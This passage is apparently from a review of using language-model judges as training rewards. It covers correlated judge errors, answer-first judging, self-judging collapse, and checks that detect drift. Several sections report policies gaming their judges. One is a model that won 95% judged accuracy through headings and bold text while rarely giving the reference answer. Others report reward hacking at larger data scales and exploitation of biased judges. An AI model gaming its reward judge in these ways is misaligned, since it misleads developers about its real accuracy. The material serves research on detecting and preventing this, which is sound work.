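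Judges can also share specific mistakes with the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much a panel's agreement is worth. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

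$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. They tested five open-weight models with two prompts each, which gave ten judges with a correlation of 0.21. By this formula they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. All three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

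A majority of the three strong judges was still right 93% of the time, far more often than a majority of the ten weaker ones, so this isn't a reason to prefer weak judges. But when one strong judge has accepted a wrong answer, agreement from another strong judge adds little reassurance. The errors of strong and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so a panel that mixes the two is more likely to disagree when one judge is wrong.

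### Committing to an answer first

A small change to the judge's procedure worked much better than adding judges. In the hidden-key experiment, a judge told to recompute the problem and reject the answer if it was uncertain still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the same model was then required to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. It could see the policy's answer in both cases.

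Under the first instruction, which only told the judge to recompute the answer, it could still read the policy's solution, find it convincing and accept it. Under the second, a wrong answer could pass only if the judge had already made the same mistake. If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the policy's, the judge can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets problems wrong, which for Qwen3-4B is about 7% of the time. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers usually differ. The 71.9% acceptance rate under the first instruction is about ten times that limit, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently.

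The researchers also used this kind of check as the training reward, with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat, as in the control.

Committing to an answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that can match. Two good explanations of the tides will always differ, so a judge that rejected every explanation unlike its own would be useless. The researchers suggest that a judge of open-ended work could commit to a rubric before reading, but they haven't tested this. A rubric also makes it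 easier for a plausible answer to appear to meet the criteria when it doesn't.

### Moral arguments that became more consistent

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, studied drift on an open-ended task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind to argue about moral dilemmas, hoping that learning to argue better would also make it judge better. The training set had 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each one, a logic program confirmed that no course of action could satisfy both conflicting duties as the researchers had encoded them.

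The policy wrote eight arguments per prompt from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the preferred argument changed with the order. The judge used the policy's current weights, so it changed at every step. But only the arguments earned rewards, so the policy was not trained to judge.

The judge was a reasonable one at the start. On human-written arguments where people had a strong preference, it agreed with them 93% of the time in the pairs that it could decide. These are the results of training, mostly on tests unrelated to the novels:

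| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes its moral verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| As judge, changes its preference when the arguments swap places | 29.9% | 38.5% |

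The policy became firmer and more consistent, but no better at noticing when a user had described a conflict unfairly. It also got slightly worse at the fables, the only one of these tests with a definite right answer. Its writing contained more "must" and "should" and fewer concessions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts takes its premises from the easiest source, usually the prompt.

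Meanwhile the judge became less consistent. Because it shared weights with the policy, training could change it, but nothing in training rewarded it for judging better. On human-written arguments, the share of pairs it couldn't decide rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, although its accuracy held steady on the pairs it could decide both before and after training. Undecided pairs count as ties in training, so a growing share of comparisons would have given the policy no information about which argument was better.

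The researchers ran each version of the training once, and no version used a fixed judge, so the results don't separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of rewarding argument quality. Consistency also improved without training when the prompt included four worked examples, which reduced changed verdicts to 2.1% but made the model much more likely to accept the user's framing. A developer who tested only whether verdicts stayed the same when the order changed would have approved both the training and the prompt.

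### When the judge's lead runs out

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple theoretical model of why such loops help at first and then slow down. A language model can often pick a good answer out of several more reliably than it can write one. As it trains on its own picks, its ordinary answers approach them in quality, and improvement slows.

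Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary answer, and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answer that it picks from several. Lower is better, and $G=U_s-U_v$ is the judge's lead over the policy. Sun and colleagues assume that both improve at rates that depend on the lead:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta(kG-b).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the policy and the judge improve, and $b/k$ is the lead at which progress stops. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

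$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-(\alpha-\beta)(kG-b).$$

If the policy improves faster than the judge, the judge's lead shrinks exponentially towards $b/k$. The policy's total improvement is $\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}$ times the amount by which the lead shrinks. For example, if $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$ and $b$ is zero, the policy improves by twice the judge's initial lead and then stops. If the two improved equally fast, the lead would never shrink and the policy would keep improving. Developers hope to achieve this by co-training the judge, but Sun and colleagues assume that it doesn't happen.

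Sun and colleagues found that exponential curves fitted ten rounds of training well. The accuracy of Phi-4-mini, one of the models they tested, rose from 30% to 45% on the competition problems it trained on. Adding answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised the final accuracy of two models on those problems by 1.2 and 3.4 points, but made almost no difference on easier problems, which both models already solved about as often as DeepSeek-V3. It hardly mattered whether the answers were added early or late. Timing may matter more when a policy is exploiting its judge, since Wolf and colleagues found that such a policy could fail to recover after going too far.

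The mathematical model's main weakness is its definition of ability. $U_s$ and $U_v$ measure the language model's certainty rather than its accuracy, so a language model that grew steadily more certain of wrong answers could produce the same curves. Part of the judge's lead is also built into the procedure, which picks the answer with the lowest uncertainty per token among those that the judge scores highly enough. The equations assume that both abilities improve, so they can describe slowing progress but not falling accuracy. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes the latter case, in which a model reinforces its own confident mistakes.

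### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that reward a model for confidence or for agreeing with itself. With all of them, accuracy rose and then fell. The methods strengthen whatever the model already tends to answer, so the timing of the fall depended mostly on the starting model. The amount of data also mattered, since training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking.

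Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and training rewards whichever answer wins a majority among three attempts. If the model says yes to a question with probability $p$, the average push towards yes is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

As in the simple version of self-rewarding, each question drifts towards its current majority answer, right or wrong.

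But the questions share a network, which can also learn a general habit of saying yes. If $z_i$ is the log-odds of yes on question $i$, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the habit affects each of $N$ questions, then

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\eta\left(\frac{F(z_i)}{N}+\lambda^2\langle F\rangle\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all the questions. What the model learns about one question comes only from that question's share of the training, whereas the habit gets a contribution from every question.

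If half of the questions lean towards yes and half towards no, the pushes on the habit cancel. A small chance imbalance still grows as long as most questions are undecided, meaning that $p$ lies between about 0.21 and 0.79. It stops growing once the individual answers have become firm, and with more questions that takes longer. Ding derives the number of questions above which the habit wins:

$$N_c\approx\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\log(F^*/F_0)},$$

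where $\delta$ is the size of the chance imbalance, $F_0$ is the push on each question at the start and $F^*$ is the largest value it can have. In a simulation where $\lambda$ was 0.1 and the model began about 62% sure of each answer, the threshold was 536 questions. Above it, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. It always agreed with itself, so its reward approached the maximum, while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

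Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version of the network that couldn't learn a shared habit never collapsed, and restoring the habit brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Its forecasts based on the starting network were right 71% of the time, no more often than always predicting collapse. Ding hasn't tested any pretrained language model.

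One of Ding's remedies was a bonus for answering yes and no equally often. It stopped the network from repeating one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another arbitrary rule that happened to produce balanced answers. So varied output doesn't show that a policy is still learning the right thing.

Ding's model has no separate judge, so applying it to co-training is partly guesswork. The same race could still occur if a policy and judge trained without outside labels converged on a habit such as a confident tone. Every prompt would reinforce the tone, while only prompts about tides would reinforce facts about tides.

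### Measurements that reveal drift early

A developer first needs a check that the judge can't influence. New questions alone are not enough. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model trained with GPT-4o as judge, whose judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95% around step 400. The model had learned to format its answers with headings, bullet points and bold text, but only 6.7% of the answers the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. Searching for the reference text would miss some good answers, but it was enough to expose the problem.

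The check should count false acceptances over time as well as comparing the pass rate with accuracy. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can shrink even while the judge gets worse at rejecting wrong answers, because an improving policy produces fewer of them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, gives an example from medical rubrics. When a weak judge credited the policy with meeting a criterion it hadn't met before, the credit was undeserved 39% of the time early in training and 65% later.

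These checks have to be frequent. In Wang's runs, the judge's false acceptance rate typically rose by about a third of the maximum possible increase within 13 to 49 steps. In experiments with deliberately biased judges, which *Checking the Checkers* also covers, policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases and never exploited the other two. Checking 200 wrong answers estimates the false acceptance rate to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to detect most of the increases in Wang's table.

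Where no answer key exists, a developer can check the judge against a separate evaluator that isn't used in training. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a policy compared its own successful attempts at programming tasks. Every ten steps, the researchers checked 200 of its comparisons against those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Late in training, agreement fell somewhat, although the policy was still improving. A developer can't tell from such a fall which of the two judges is wrong, but can use it to decide when people should review the comparisons.

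*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a stricter evaluator, a panel of three frontier models from different companies that all had to agree that an answer met a criterion. The paper treats the panel's verdict as a better reference than the training judge, but not as the truth. That caution seems right, given the shared errors that Hossain and colleagues found. The panel also used the same rubric as the training judge, so it could not reveal faults in the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run with a strong judge in which undeserved credit did not increase, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

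Research on agents that train together with a library of written skills suggests another test. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), altering the skills after training lowered success to 5 to 13 points below its peak in the worst cases, and merely rewording them lowered it by 10.9 points in one setting. A skill library helps the agent act rather than scoring it, but a policy could become similarly dependent on one judge's preferences. To check, a developer could reword the judge's instructions without changing their meaning and score the same answers again. If the policy's advantage over its earlier versions disappeared, it had probably adapted to the original wording rather than learned to write better.

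For essays, all of these measurements eventually depend on people reading some of the answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. The labels should cover recent answers from the policy, because the judge in the moral-argument study had agreed well with people on human-written text before training began. The developer should also set aside some labels and never use them to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, because selection can inflate a score, as it probably did for GAD.
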